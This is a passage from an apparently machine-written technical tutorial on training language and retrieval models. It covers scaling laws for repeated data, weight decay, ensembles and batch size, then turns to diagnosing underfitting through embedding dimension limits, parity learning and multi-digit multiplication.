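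In this formula, repeating tokens reduces the data term but increases the penalty. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, going from one epoch to eight lowers the data term by about 0.83 nats and raises the penalty by 0.20, so the model gets much better. Going from eight to sixteen lowers the data term by only another 0.15 and raises the penalty by another 0.23, so the model gets worse.

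A second version of the law raises $N/U$ to a fitted power. The most flexible one uses the penalty

$$P\cdot R^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa},\qquad \delta\approx1.68,\quad \kappa\approx1.35,\quad \gamma\approx0.64.$$

Since $\delta$ is above 1, each extra epoch increases the penalty by more than the one before. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the penalty by about 2.5, and doubling the unique text divides it by about 1.8. For the 250-million-parameter model, this version gives a penalty of 0.13 nats at eight epochs and 0.48 at sixteen. This version explains 99% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 95% for the simplest form, so the simplest form is good enough for a first estimate.

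### Larger models for fewer epochs

To test the law, Lovelace and colleagues took three scaling laws and trained the model that each predicted would be best for 500 million unique tokens and $2\times10^{19}$ operations. That budget fixes the number of parameters times the number of epochs at about 6.7 billion. They compared the models by *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the loss in nats. A perplexity of $k$ means that predicting the next token is roughly as hard as choosing among $k$ equally likely tokens. The loss columns below are calculated by putting their fitted constants into the flexible version of the law.

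| Parameters | Epochs | Limited size | Limited data | Penalty | Predicted perplexity | Measured perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 10 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 21.1 | 20.44 |
| 950 million | 7 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.7 | 19.34 |
| 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 18.4 | 17.73 |

Without the penalty, the 700-million-parameter model would have the lowest predicted loss, and it is the optimal size under the Chinchilla law. With the penalty, the predicted ranking reverses and matches the measured perplexities.

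The evidence from practical tasks is weaker. On 19 language tasks, the 2.2-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 1.34 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.38 for the 700-million-parameter model. This difference of 0.04 could be chance, because when Lovelace and colleagues trained another configuration twice, the two runs averaged 1.30 and 1.36 despite having nearly identical perplexities.

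The law also assumes that all the available compute must be used. For $3\times10^{19}$ operations on the same text, it predicted that 5 billion parameters trained for two epochs would be best, but that model reached a perplexity of 18.16. The 2.2-billion-parameter model reached a lower perplexity with a third less compute. At this weight decay, it may be better to leave extra compute unused or use it in another way.

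### Why earlier advice favoured smaller models

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, recommended the opposite: smaller models and more epochs. They kept the form of the scaling law but replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller effective number,

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\Big(1+R^*\big(1-e^{-R/R^*}\big)\Big).$$

In the scaling law from the 2023 analysis, the first repeats count almost as much as fresh text and later ones count less, so the effective amount of text never exceeds $1+R^*$ times the unique text. The law similarly counts extra parameters for less once a model is larger than its unique text would normally justify. Under this law, extra epochs can stop helping but can never raise the loss. Kim and colleagues note that the analysis left out most of the runs that overfitted.

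That explains why the law missed the harm from repetition, but Lovelace and colleagues trace the advice on size to poorly fitting constants. Muennighoff and colleagues took the constants for the basic three-term law from earlier runs by Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different text processing and training code. These constants explained only 71% of the variation among the 2023 study's single-epoch runs, which involved no repetition, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. The discount on extra parameters had mostly been correcting for the poor fit. It almost disappeared once the constants were refitted, and the 2023 law itself then predicted better results from larger models trained for fewer epochs.

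The reanalysis is persuasive because it uses the original runs. The 2023 study's broader finding, that repetition helps with diminishing returns, still holds. But the size of the penalty differs between setups. On the 2023 runs, $P$ is about 0.003, an eighth of its value on Lovelace and colleagues' own runs, and $\delta$ is close to 1. Using more strictly filtered text with the same training setup changed $P$ by only 5%.

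Chai and Xiong (2026) checked this independently in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, comparing runs that repeated data with single-epoch runs of the same model on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss from repetition depended on $R\cdot N/U$, the same quantity as in the simplest penalty, raised to a power of 1.07. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about five epochs when the model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and after about ten epochs when it trained on 300.

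They also show why studies can seem to disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. With a fixed amount of unique text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model, but it barely changed when the unique text grew in proportion to model size.

Chai and Xiong advise increasing model size and epochs together until the loss stops improving, which for 500 million tokens happens at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. The contrasting advice to use larger models for fewer epochs applies to large budgets. Their formula also predicts that, beyond the minimum, extra compute raises the loss however it is divided between model size and epochs.

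The two studies differ on where the minimum is. With Lovelace and colleagues' constants, it is near one billion parameters and four epochs, about six times the model size found in the other study for the same amount of text. The studies used different optimisers, text and tokenisers, so a developer needs pilot runs to find the right size.

### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay discourages a model from memorising its training data. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, applies it by shrinking every parameter at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.1, that is 0.002% per step. A parameter stays large only if training updates keep pushing it away from zero. This plausibly favours common patterns over memorised details because common patterns contribute to the updates at nearly every step, while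 a detail found in only one passage contributes once per epoch.

When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, $P$ fell by about 70%, but the loss after a single epoch rose. Stronger weight decay therefore helps only when the data are repeated enough to offset that rise. With 250 million unique tokens, the two settings should reach equal loss at about $3\times10^{18}$ operations. At $10^{19}$ operations, the best predicted configuration was 3 billion parameters for two epochs with a weight decay of 0.1 (perplexity 23.13), and 1 billion parameters for six epochs with a weight decay of 1.0 (perplexity 20.34). The case for training for very few epochs therefore depends partly on using weak weight decay.

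Weight decay can also be too strong. At 3.0, $P$ was 29 times lower than at 0.1, but single-epoch results were so much worse that, with 400 million unique tokens, 3.0 was never the best setting within the compute range considered. The best weight decay rises with compute and falls as the amount of unique text grows.

Kim and colleagues studied training with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of epochs tuned for each. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, more than 30 times the usual value, for the models with 600 million and 1.4 billion. The best number of epochs fell from 16 to 8.

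With these settings, the loss fell steadily as models grew, much as the best ridge penalty removed the peak in the regression example. Their fitted curve, with $N$ in billions, is

$$L = 3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}.$$

The best loss without this tuning was about 3.75, so adding parameters fixes the failure once weight decay is strong enough. But the benefit soon shrinks. At 1.4 billion parameters, the predicted loss is already within 0.04 nats of 3.43, its limit as model size grows.

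Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar effect with 100 million unique tokens. Tuning weight decay along with the learning rate and epochs reduced the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. They also trained models to predict the next token with some earlier tokens hidden at random, which makes it harder to rely on memorised wording. This lowered the loss by a further 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, but the method requires a second calculation on each batch.

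Strong weight decay does not always help. Kim and colleagues found no benefit from it when they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text.

### When to stop

The simplest remedy is to keep the version of the model with the lowest loss on held-out text. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained an 85-million-parameter model on 10 to 100 million tokens without weight decay. Training loss kept falling, but held-out loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose.

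With 100 million tokens, the number of epochs needed to reach the minimum loss fell from 21 to 6 as models grew from 11 million to 680 million parameters. The larger models still generally had a lower minimum loss, so overfitting sooner is not by itself a reason to choose a smaller model. A comparison at a fixed 20 epochs would have favoured the small models only because the large ones had trained for too long.

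The effect of more text on the best number of epochs is less clear. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the best number fell from 14 to 9 as the text grew tenfold. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found that it rose with more text. Min tuned weight decay and batch size, which may explain the difference.

The learning rate complicates early stopping. Many training runs gradually reduce it to near zero, so a model saved halfway through has not benefited from the final reduction. A fair comparison of four epochs with eight therefore requires separate runs, each completing its own learning-rate schedule. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the learning rate constant.

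### Averaging several models

A developer can train several smaller models instead of one large one, using the same text but different random starting values for each. The *ensemble* averages the models' *logits*, the scores that a model computes for each possible next token before turning them into probabilities.

Yang and colleagues compared an ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models with one model of twice the width. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters, so the two options take about the same compute to train. The ensemble's loss was 0.16 nats per token lower, or about 15% lower perplexity. Across six model configurations, the ensembles' advantage over larger single models ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 nats. However, none of the models used weight decay, which put the larger ones at a disadvantage because they overfit sooner.

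Kim and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they tuned weight decay. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. According to their fitted curve, even infinitely many 150-million-parameter models would not have reached 3.43, so the members can't be too small.

For squared error, a short calculation shows what averaging removes. Suppose there are $K$ models. Let $S$ be the average squared error of one model, and $C$ the average product of the errors that two different models make on the same example. The error of the averaged prediction is the mean of the $K$ individual errors. Squaring that mean gives $K$ squares and $K(K-1)$ products of different errors, all divided by $K^2$:

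$$\text{ensemble error}=\frac{K\,S+K(K-1)\,C}{K^2}=C+\frac{S-C}{K}.$$

If $S$ is 1.0 and $C$ is 0.6, averaging four models gives an error of 0.7, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.6. Averaging shrinks $S-C$, the part that varies with the models' random starting values. It leaves $C$, which contains the models' shared bias and the error from training on the same sample. If none of the models can represent a pattern, or if they all learn a misleading coincidence in the text, they make the same mistake and averaging doesn't remove it. Averaging therefore removes only part of the variance in the earlier accounting, because that variance also includes differences between training samples.

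The same $1/K$ pattern holds approximately for language models, although they are not trained with squared error. When Yang and colleagues averaged up to 20 models, the loss above its estimated floor fell almost in proportion to $1/K$. The part of the loss that averaging can remove grew about tenfold between the first thousand training steps and epoch 40. An ensemble can therefore train for longer than a single model before its loss starts to rise. Kim and colleagues got better large ensembles by using twice the epochs and half the weight decay that suited a single model.

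Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the limit of their combined recipe, which uses larger models and more of them in an ensemble. They extrapolated twice to estimate this limit, which has infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Weight decay and tuning alone were equivalent to 2.09 times as much text for the best single model they trained, and 2.29 times at the extrapolated limit.

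Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one of its members. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. Training an ensemble also takes a lot of compute. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reduced this by using a single budget of repeated epochs to produce a population of complementary models, and matched a strong ensemble with far fewer epochs.

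### Batch size and the order of the text

Batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update, also affects overfitting. Min trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion unique tokens, tuning the other settings for each batch size. The loss was lowest at a batch size near 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. Training recipes for models of similar size commonly use 512 to 2,048 sequences.

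| Parameters | Best loss, batch of 512 | Best loss, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

Tripling the parameters from 474 million to 1.5 billion lowers the loss by 0.116 with the small batch but by only 0.012 with the large batch. Someone who tried only the large batch might conclude that the data can't support a larger model.

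Smaller batches give noisier updates, and Min suggests that the noise discourages overfitting. Consistent with this, the large-batch model eventually had lower training loss but higher validation loss. Reducing the batch size to 16 sequences made validation loss worse, because the extra updates also led to overfitting. With a batch size of 64 sequences, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for 20 epochs instead of 8, and a weight decay of 0.3 remained best throughout. The very strong weight decay in Kim and colleagues' experiments may therefore be unnecessary in less extreme settings. Their largest model had seven parameters per unique token, compared with 1.5 for Min's.

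How text is repeated also affects the loss. Training sequences often contain several joined documents. Reshuffling the documents and joining them differently in each epoch lowered the loss from 3.124 to 3.064 at the large batch size, but only from 2.977 to 2.971 at the small one. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one part of the text several times before moving on to the next could raise the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though every token appeared equally often in training.

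Small batches make training slower because the updates have to happen one after another. When time is short, a larger batch can be better because the model gets through more text.

### A procedure for a fixed data set

The experiments support roughly the following order of work:

1. Remove duplicates, set aside whole documents for validation and testing, and count the unique tokens that remain. Duplicates shared between training and validation text make memorising look like generalising.
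2. Divide the unique tokens by 20 to get a rough model size for a single epoch. If that model uses up the compute budget, there is no need to repeat the text.
3. If there is compute left, compare several batch sizes on a small model, including ones below the usual size. Reshuffle the documents in every epoch.
4. Train two or three model sizes for 1, 4, 8 and 16 epochs, with weight decay of 0.1 and 1.0. Let each run finish its learning-rate schedule, and use the results to estimate $P$.
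5. Compare the model sizes at their best number of epochs. If validation loss still falls with size, try a larger model. If it rises, increase weight decay and tune the epochs again before making the model smaller.
6. When a larger model brings little improvement, train a second model with different random starting values and average the two. If that helps more than doubling the parameters, add more models, and train a single model on their output if the ensemble is too expensive to run.
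7. Use the test set once, on the final choice.

Researchers have tested these steps separately, not as a complete procedure, and only on small models.

| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 11 million to 680 million | 10 million to 100 million |
| Xu and colleagues | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 100 million to 400 million |
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million to 1.4 billion | 200 million to 1.6 billion |
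| Min | 153 million to 1.5 billion | 333 million to 3 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 15 million to 1 billion | 50 million to 6 billion |

Lovelace and colleagues also trained a few models with up to 5 billion parameters to check their predictions, but their law covers at most 16 epochs. Chai and Xiong's largest model had 2 billion parameters. Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, and estimated that the best run would last about 214 epochs and take more than 22 years. Min treats these figures as illustrative, since none of the experiments came near that scale.

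## Finding the cause of underfitting

If a model's training loss levels off too high, and the earlier checks have ruled out noise and pseudorandom data, three causes remain. The architecture may be unable to express the answer with any parameter values. Suitable values may exist, but training doesn't find them. Or training may have stopped too soon, while it was still making progress. All three can produce the same flat loss curve. Adding parameters is the obvious remedy for the first, but it may do nothing for the other two.

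### What each test rules out

| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fit 50 examples exactly | The training code works, and the model can at least memorise | There is a bug, a bad learning rate or a far too rigid model, and more data won't help |
| Set the parameters by hand, or find a published construction | The architecture can express the answer | This proves little, since other values might work |
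| Enlarge the model | Size mattered, though perhaps only because it made training easier | A moderate shortage of parameters is not the cause |
| Add a hint or intermediate targets during training | The architecture can express the answer, and training had not found it | The hint may be a poor one, or the architecture may be at fault |
| Train several times longer | Training had stopped too soon | This is weak evidence that training is stuck |

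The straight line fitted to electricity use fails the first test on just three days, one cold, one mild and one hot. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can memorise 50 examples without learning the rule behind them. The shop's model that looks up the minute of each sale would easily pass this way.

Enlarging the model is the test people most often misread. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, trained small networks of one design to multiply binary numbers, ten times at each size with different random starting values. With 81 parameters, 3 of the 10 runs succeeded, compared with 9 at 161 parameters and all 10 at 321. The three successes prove that 81 parameters can express the rule, so the other seven runs failed because training did not find it. The extra parameters helped training find a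 rule that the smaller network could already express. Repeating a failed run a few times is therefore worthwhile, since one success shows that the architecture can express the rule.

A hint should affect only training. If the model also receives the hint as an input after training, the task is different and easier.

### Training that is slow but would get there

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) gives an example where training for longer would work in principle. The input is the height of a curve at 100 evenly spaced points, and the curve consists of a few straight pieces. The model has to output where the slope changes and by how much. The exact answer at each point is the sum of the heights on either side minus twice the height at that point. A single linear layer with 100 × 100 weights can compute this, and its loss has no false minima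 where training could get stuck. But in runs of up to 50,000 iterations, it converged very slowly and made clear errors at the corners of the curve.

Training is slow because the loss is far steeper in some directions than in others. The step size must be small enough for the steepest direction, or training diverges, but such small steps hardly move the parameters in the shallow directions. The number of steps needed grows with the *condition number*, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the condition number increases at least as fast as $n^{3.5}$ for $n$ points. For 100 points it is about 130 million, and by their theorem plain gradient descent needs more than 60 million steps.

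A deeper network with several hidden layers also missed the corners. Using fewer parameters worked better. A convolutional layer, which applies the same three weights at every point, needs a number of steps that grows as $n^3$. Rescaling the inputs as well, so that all directions were about equally steep, removed this dependence on $n$, and the network quickly became very accurate.

The loss in a slow run like this can look flat on an ordinary plot, but a logarithmic scale often shows that it is still falling. If it is, a different optimiser or rescaled inputs are worth trying before a larger model.

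### Retrieval with one vector per document

Many search systems convert each document in advance into a vector of $d$ numbers, its *embedding*. A *query encoder* turns the query into another vector of $d$ numbers. The system scores each document by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, then returns the $k$ documents with the highest scores.

If the dimension $d$ is too small, there are some combinations of documents that no query can return. In two dimensions, vectors of length 1 lie on a circle, and a query returns the documents nearest to it on that circle. With 46 documents there are 1,035 possible pairs, but the top two results are always neighbours on the circle, so queries can return only 46 of those pairs. Training can rearrange the documents and change which pairs are neighbours, but there will still be only 46.

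Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derive a general limit. They require each relevant document to score at least $2\gamma$ above each irrelevant one, where $\gamma$ is the *margin*, and they ask for a query that returns each possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$. Take two different sets, $S$ and $T$, with a document $i$ that is only in $S$ and a document $j$ that is only in $T$. The query for $S$ must score $i$ above $j$ by $2\gamma$, and the query for $T$ must do the reverse. Adding the two conditions gives

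$$(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma .$$

The difference between two document vectors of length 1 is at most 2, so the two query vectors must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows as the $d$th power of the radius, which limits the number of queries:

$$\binom{n}{k}\le\Big(1+\frac1\gamma\Big)^{d}.$$

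With a margin of 0.1 and a million documents, a system needs at least 12 dimensions to be able to return any pair, 425 to return any set of 100, and 3,296 to return any set of 1,000. Web-scale systems mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. The limit is therefore no obstacle for pairs, but it is a serious obstacle for a system that must be able to return any large set.

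#### Optimising the vectors directly

Weller and colleagues then tested how many dimensions are needed in practice. They gave each document and each possible pair of documents its own vector and trained these vectors directly, without any text. For each dimension, they added documents one at a time until training could no longer get every pair right. Twelve dimensions were enough for 46 documents, but 100 documents took more than 18. A cubic curve fitted to these small cases predicts that training would start to fail at about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. They regard this as the best case for any encoder, because a real one also has to work from text.

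But training can fail to find suitable vectors even when they exist. A construction from 1985 shows that $2k+1$ dimensions are enough to return every set of $k$ documents from a collection of any size, so five are enough for pairs. Weller and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix but object that it requires unlimited numerical precision. For pairs among a million documents, the construction's guaranteed margin is only about $4\times10^{-26}$, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

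Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a different loss in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* Weller and colleagues had used InfoNCE, which divides each query's score among the documents. The *sigmoid loss* instead treats each pair of query and document as a separate yes-or-no question. Training with the sigmoid loss succeeded at close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents, while InfoNCE again needed far more. Much of the apparent limit on dimension was therefore a failure of training. The sigmoid loss also reached larger margins at the same dimension. A plausible reason is that the sigmoid loss, unlike InfoNCE, reaches its minimum exactly when the vectors separate relevant from irrelevant documents.

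Bangachev and colleagues also prove that a dimension proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ is enough to get close to the largest margin possible in any dimension, and that this is necessary if every set of $k$ documents must be retrievable. For pairs, going from a million documents to a billion increases this quantity by only about half. This helps to explain how embeddings with around 1,000 dimensions can work for huge collections, although the theorem does not give a practical value for the constant of proportionality.

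#### Real encoders

To test real encoders, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a set of 50,000 short texts listing what invented people like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a certain thing, and the right answers are always two people from the same group of 46. Single-vector models with up to 4,096 dimensions struggled to find even 20% of the right answers among their top 100 results. When the collection contained only the 46 relevant texts, the best model put 54% of the right answers in its top two. Too few dimensions can't be the cause, since 12 are enough to hold all these pairs.

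Scores rose with embedding dimension, which could mislead someone who tested only larger embeddings. Many of the shorter embeddings were truncated from longer ones, and some models had not been trained for truncation.

Fine-tuning narrows down the cause. When Weller and colleagues trained a 1,024-dimensional model on the test queries themselves, it put 99.8% of the right answers in its top ten. When they trained it on similar queries about other things, it put only 2.8% there. The model could express these answers, but it had not learned the general rule of matching the thing in the query to the thing in the text.

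Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, turned this into a reusable check. They kept a system's document vectors fixed and, for each query, searched directly for a vector that ranks the right documents on top. This search is a *convex* problem, so it has no false minima. On nearly all of 20 data sets, such vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the right documents, while trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50% and were often below 25%.

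On one group of data sets, a fine-tuned encoder with 4 billion parameters retrieved 98% of the right documents for its training queries but only 25% for new ones. On LIMIT, it learned the training queries perfectly but reached only 7% on new ones. A model that keeps a separate vector for each token, which makes it easier to match words, reached 99.8%. This improvement came from a different inductive bias, not from fitting the training set more closely.

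The direct search uses the right answers, so it shows only that a suitable vector exists for each query, not that any encoder could compute all of them from text. Wikum and colleagues note that better fine-tuning might narrow the gap. The check still helps in choosing a remedy. If no query vector returns the right documents, the system needs more dimensions or several vectors per document. If one does, the training loss, the training queries and the design of the encoder are better places to look.

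### Parity, which a network can express but not find

Wikum and colleagues also constructed a retrieval task in which a small network could encode queries perfectly, but any method that learns only from averages over the training data would need exponentially many such averages. The task is based on *parity*. Each input consists of $d$ bits, and the label is whether a hidden subset of them has an odd or even sum. If the hidden subset is bits 2, 5 and 9, flipping any one of those bits flips the label, and the other bits have no effect.

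A network with one hidden layer of $d$ units can compute any parity, and one can set its weights by hand. Let $t$ be the number of ones in the hidden subset. Each hidden unit is a *ReLU*, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, written $\sigma$ here. Then

$$1-2\,\sigma(t)+4\sum_{i=1}^{d-1}(-1)^{i+1}\sigma(t-i)$$

is 1 when $t$ is even and −1 when it is odd. The output falls from 1 to −1 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, and each further unit reverses the slope at the next whole number. For 30 bits, 30 hidden units are enough.

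Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave their networks ten times as many hidden units as input bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as the number of input bits grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing.

#### Why the gradient is uninformative

At each step, training follows the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. To find the hidden subset, training needs a gradient that depends on which subset is the right one. Let $F_h(w)$ be the average loss at parameter values $w$ when $h$ is the true parity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure how much the gradient varies as $h$ ranges over all $2^d$ parities, and they prove that

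$$\mathbb{E}_h\big\|\nabla F_h(w)-\mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla F_{h'}(w)\big\|^2\;\le\;\frac{G(w)^2}{2^d},$$

where $G(w)^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of the derivative of the network's output with respect to its parameters.

The proof for squared error uses the loss $\tfrac12(p-h)^2$, where $p(x)$ is the network's output and $h(x)$ is the true parity. If $g(x)$ is the derivative of the output, the gradient is the average of $(p(x)-h(x))\,g(x)$, and only the average of $h(x)g(x)$ depends on the true parity. That average measures how strongly $g$ correlates with $h$. Any two different parities are uncorrelated on uniformly random bits, so $g$ cannot correlate strongly with many of them. Its squared correlations with all $2^d$ parities add up to at most $G^2$, so they average at most $G^2/2^d$.

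For $d=30$ there are about 1.07 billion parities. The square root of that is about 33,000, so the gradient typically differs from its average over all subsets by no more than $G/33{,}000$. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of $B$ examples, with a sampling error of roughly $G/\sqrt{B}$. The part of the gradient that identifies the subset stands out from this error only if a batch contains about a billion examples.

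Adding units doesn't help because the bound holds for any architecture. A wider or deeper network can have a larger $G$, but the sampling error grows in proportion, so the ratio of the two stays the same. The task fixes the number of candidate subsets, and each additional input bit doubles the batch needed.

The examples contain enough information to identify the subset. Each one gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, for the 30 unknown yes-or-no choices that define the subset. By an argument in Wikum and colleagues' proof, 40 random examples determine the subset with more than 99.9% probability, and Gaussian elimination then finds it almost instantly if no label is wrong.

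The bound concerns the average gradient at one setting of the parameters, so it does not prove that every gradient method fails. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) both point out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual random inputs. The 2018 paper also conjectures that ordinary gradient descent could learn parities in a feasible time from carefully chosen starting weights, without knowing the subset in advance. For standard starting weights, theory and experiment both suggest that training will not work at this scale.

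#### When parity becomes learnable

Small subsets are easier to learn. If the hidden subset contains exactly 3 of the 30 bits, there are 4,060 candidates instead of a billion, so the bound allows the gradient to vary by as much as $G/64$, which a batch of a few thousand examples could detect. The actual variation may be smaller, since this is only an upper limit, but the bound no longer rules out a detectable signal.

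Uneven inputs can also help, because the proof relies on parities being uncorrelated, and uneven inputs make them correlated. If each bit is 1 only a tenth of the time, two parities whose subsets differ by a single bit have a correlation of 0.8. A network can then make partial progress by finding a subset that is nearly right.

Adding intermediate targets can make training succeed where it would otherwise fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network $k$ small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. With only the final answer as the target, training worked for one or two images but failed completely at three, even after 20,000 iterations. When a second loss also trained the network to classify each image's slope, the same architecture reached a good solution within 2,500 iterations. Classifying the slopes and computing their parity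 were each easy on their own. But with only the final answer as the target, the gradient contained almost no information about how to classify a single image, because whether an "up" makes the answer odd or even depends on all the other images.

### Multi-digit multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. The model had to output the answer directly, starting with the units digit. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the full products, and it did no better on its own training examples, so it was underfitting.

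The loss for each digit showed that the model soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. On the four digits in between, the loss stopped falling.

Number the digits of the factors $a$ and $b$ from the right, starting at 0. Long multiplication computes a running value for each position $k$,

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+\Big\lfloor\frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10}\Big\rfloor ,$$

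whose last digit is the digit of the answer and whose remaining digits are the carry. For 12 × 34, the running values are 8, then 6 + 4 = 10, then 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. The units digit depends on a single product of digits. In a four-digit multiplication, the fourth digit from the right depends on four products and on a carry that six others feed into.

Bai and colleagues tried several of the tests from the table:

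- A model with 12 layers also got about 1% of the products right.
- Training for 60 epochs instead of 13 changed nothing.
- An *auxiliary loss* rewarded the two-layer model for having $\hat c_k$ available in its internal quantities when it produces digit $k$. Accuracy rose to 99%.
- Another hint, *implicit chain-of-thought*, put the written steps of the calculation into the training examples and removed a few tokens of them each epoch until none were left. Accuracy reached 100%.

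Neither hint gave the model any steps to read at test time. The two-layer architecture can therefore express the answer, but standard training didn't find it. The evidence on model size is less complete. Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95%, so a much larger pretrained model may get most products right without either hint.

They attribute the failure to long-range dependency: each digit of the answer depends on many digits far away in the text. In the model trained with implicit chain-of-thought, changing one digit of a factor affected the answer digits that it should, but this didn't happen in the standard model. The running value was also much easier to read from the internal quantities of the model trained with implicit chain-of-thought. That model's first layer stored products of pairs of digits at different positions, and its second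 layer collected the products needed.

#### The same task on a grid

Wei objects that the long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line. He places two binary numbers along the sides of a grid and fills each cell with the product of its row's bit and its column's bit. At every step, values move diagonally towards the first column, where each cell passes its carry to its neighbour, so no cell depends on another more than one place away.

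A network with 321 parameters, applied to every cell, learned this rule in 15 seconds from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. Wei then let it run until the grid stopped changing. It was right on every product he tested, up to numbers of 4,096 bits (more than 1,200 decimal digits).

This is good evidence that multiplication doesn't require long-range dependency, but the network had a much easier job than Bai and colleagues' transformer:

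- The grid already contains all the products of individual bits, so the network only has to add them up.
- Training supplied the correct next state for random intermediate states. That is an intermediate target at every step, a stronger hint than the auxiliary loss.
- One of the two inputs for each cell directly encodes whether its value is odd or even, which is what a binary carry depends on.
- The network can take more steps for longer numbers, about 4,100 for the longest, while a transformer that answers directly has a fixed number of layers per digit.
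- Wei tested only binary numbers, and decimal carries are more complicated.

The experiment changed all of these together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the grid. Wei did train transformers and Mamba, a network that processes its input in sequence, on the same grid with the same targets. They learned the single steps perfectly but failed on larger numbers when he ran the steps repeatedly, so the grid alone was not enough. (He reports perfect single steps for all five alternatives, which is puzzling for one of them. It processes each cell in isolation, so it has no way to know which values are about to arrive from the neighbours.)

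The two studies are compatible. A transformer that reads digits in a line and learns only from final answers faces a long-range dependency. Bai and colleagues show that it can learn to handle this dependency with an auxiliary loss as a hint, while Wei shows that a different layout removes the dependency. Someone whose model is stuck could try either approach. The auxiliary loss is usually the smaller change, but a new layout may be worth the extra work if the model has to handle much longer inputs than it trained on.

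Both results come from small models that answer without writing out steps. Larger systems can write out the calculation or call a calculator, and Bai and colleagues note that some recent commercial models that solve multi-digit multiplication may rely on such tools. The failure on the middle digits is therefore evidence about one way of training rather than the limits of current systems.

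## Checking what a compressed representation keeps

The third failure, keeping the wrong detail, happens when a representation has limited room and training fills it with whatever lowers the training loss most. A larger encoder doesn't necessarily help, because if it still outputs ten numbers, the representation has no more room than before.

### How limited room gets divided

Suppose an image consists of two independent, normally distributed quantities, a background with variance 9 and an object with variance 1. The training task is to store the image in few bits and rebuild it with small squared error. In a later task, the label to predict is the sign of the object.

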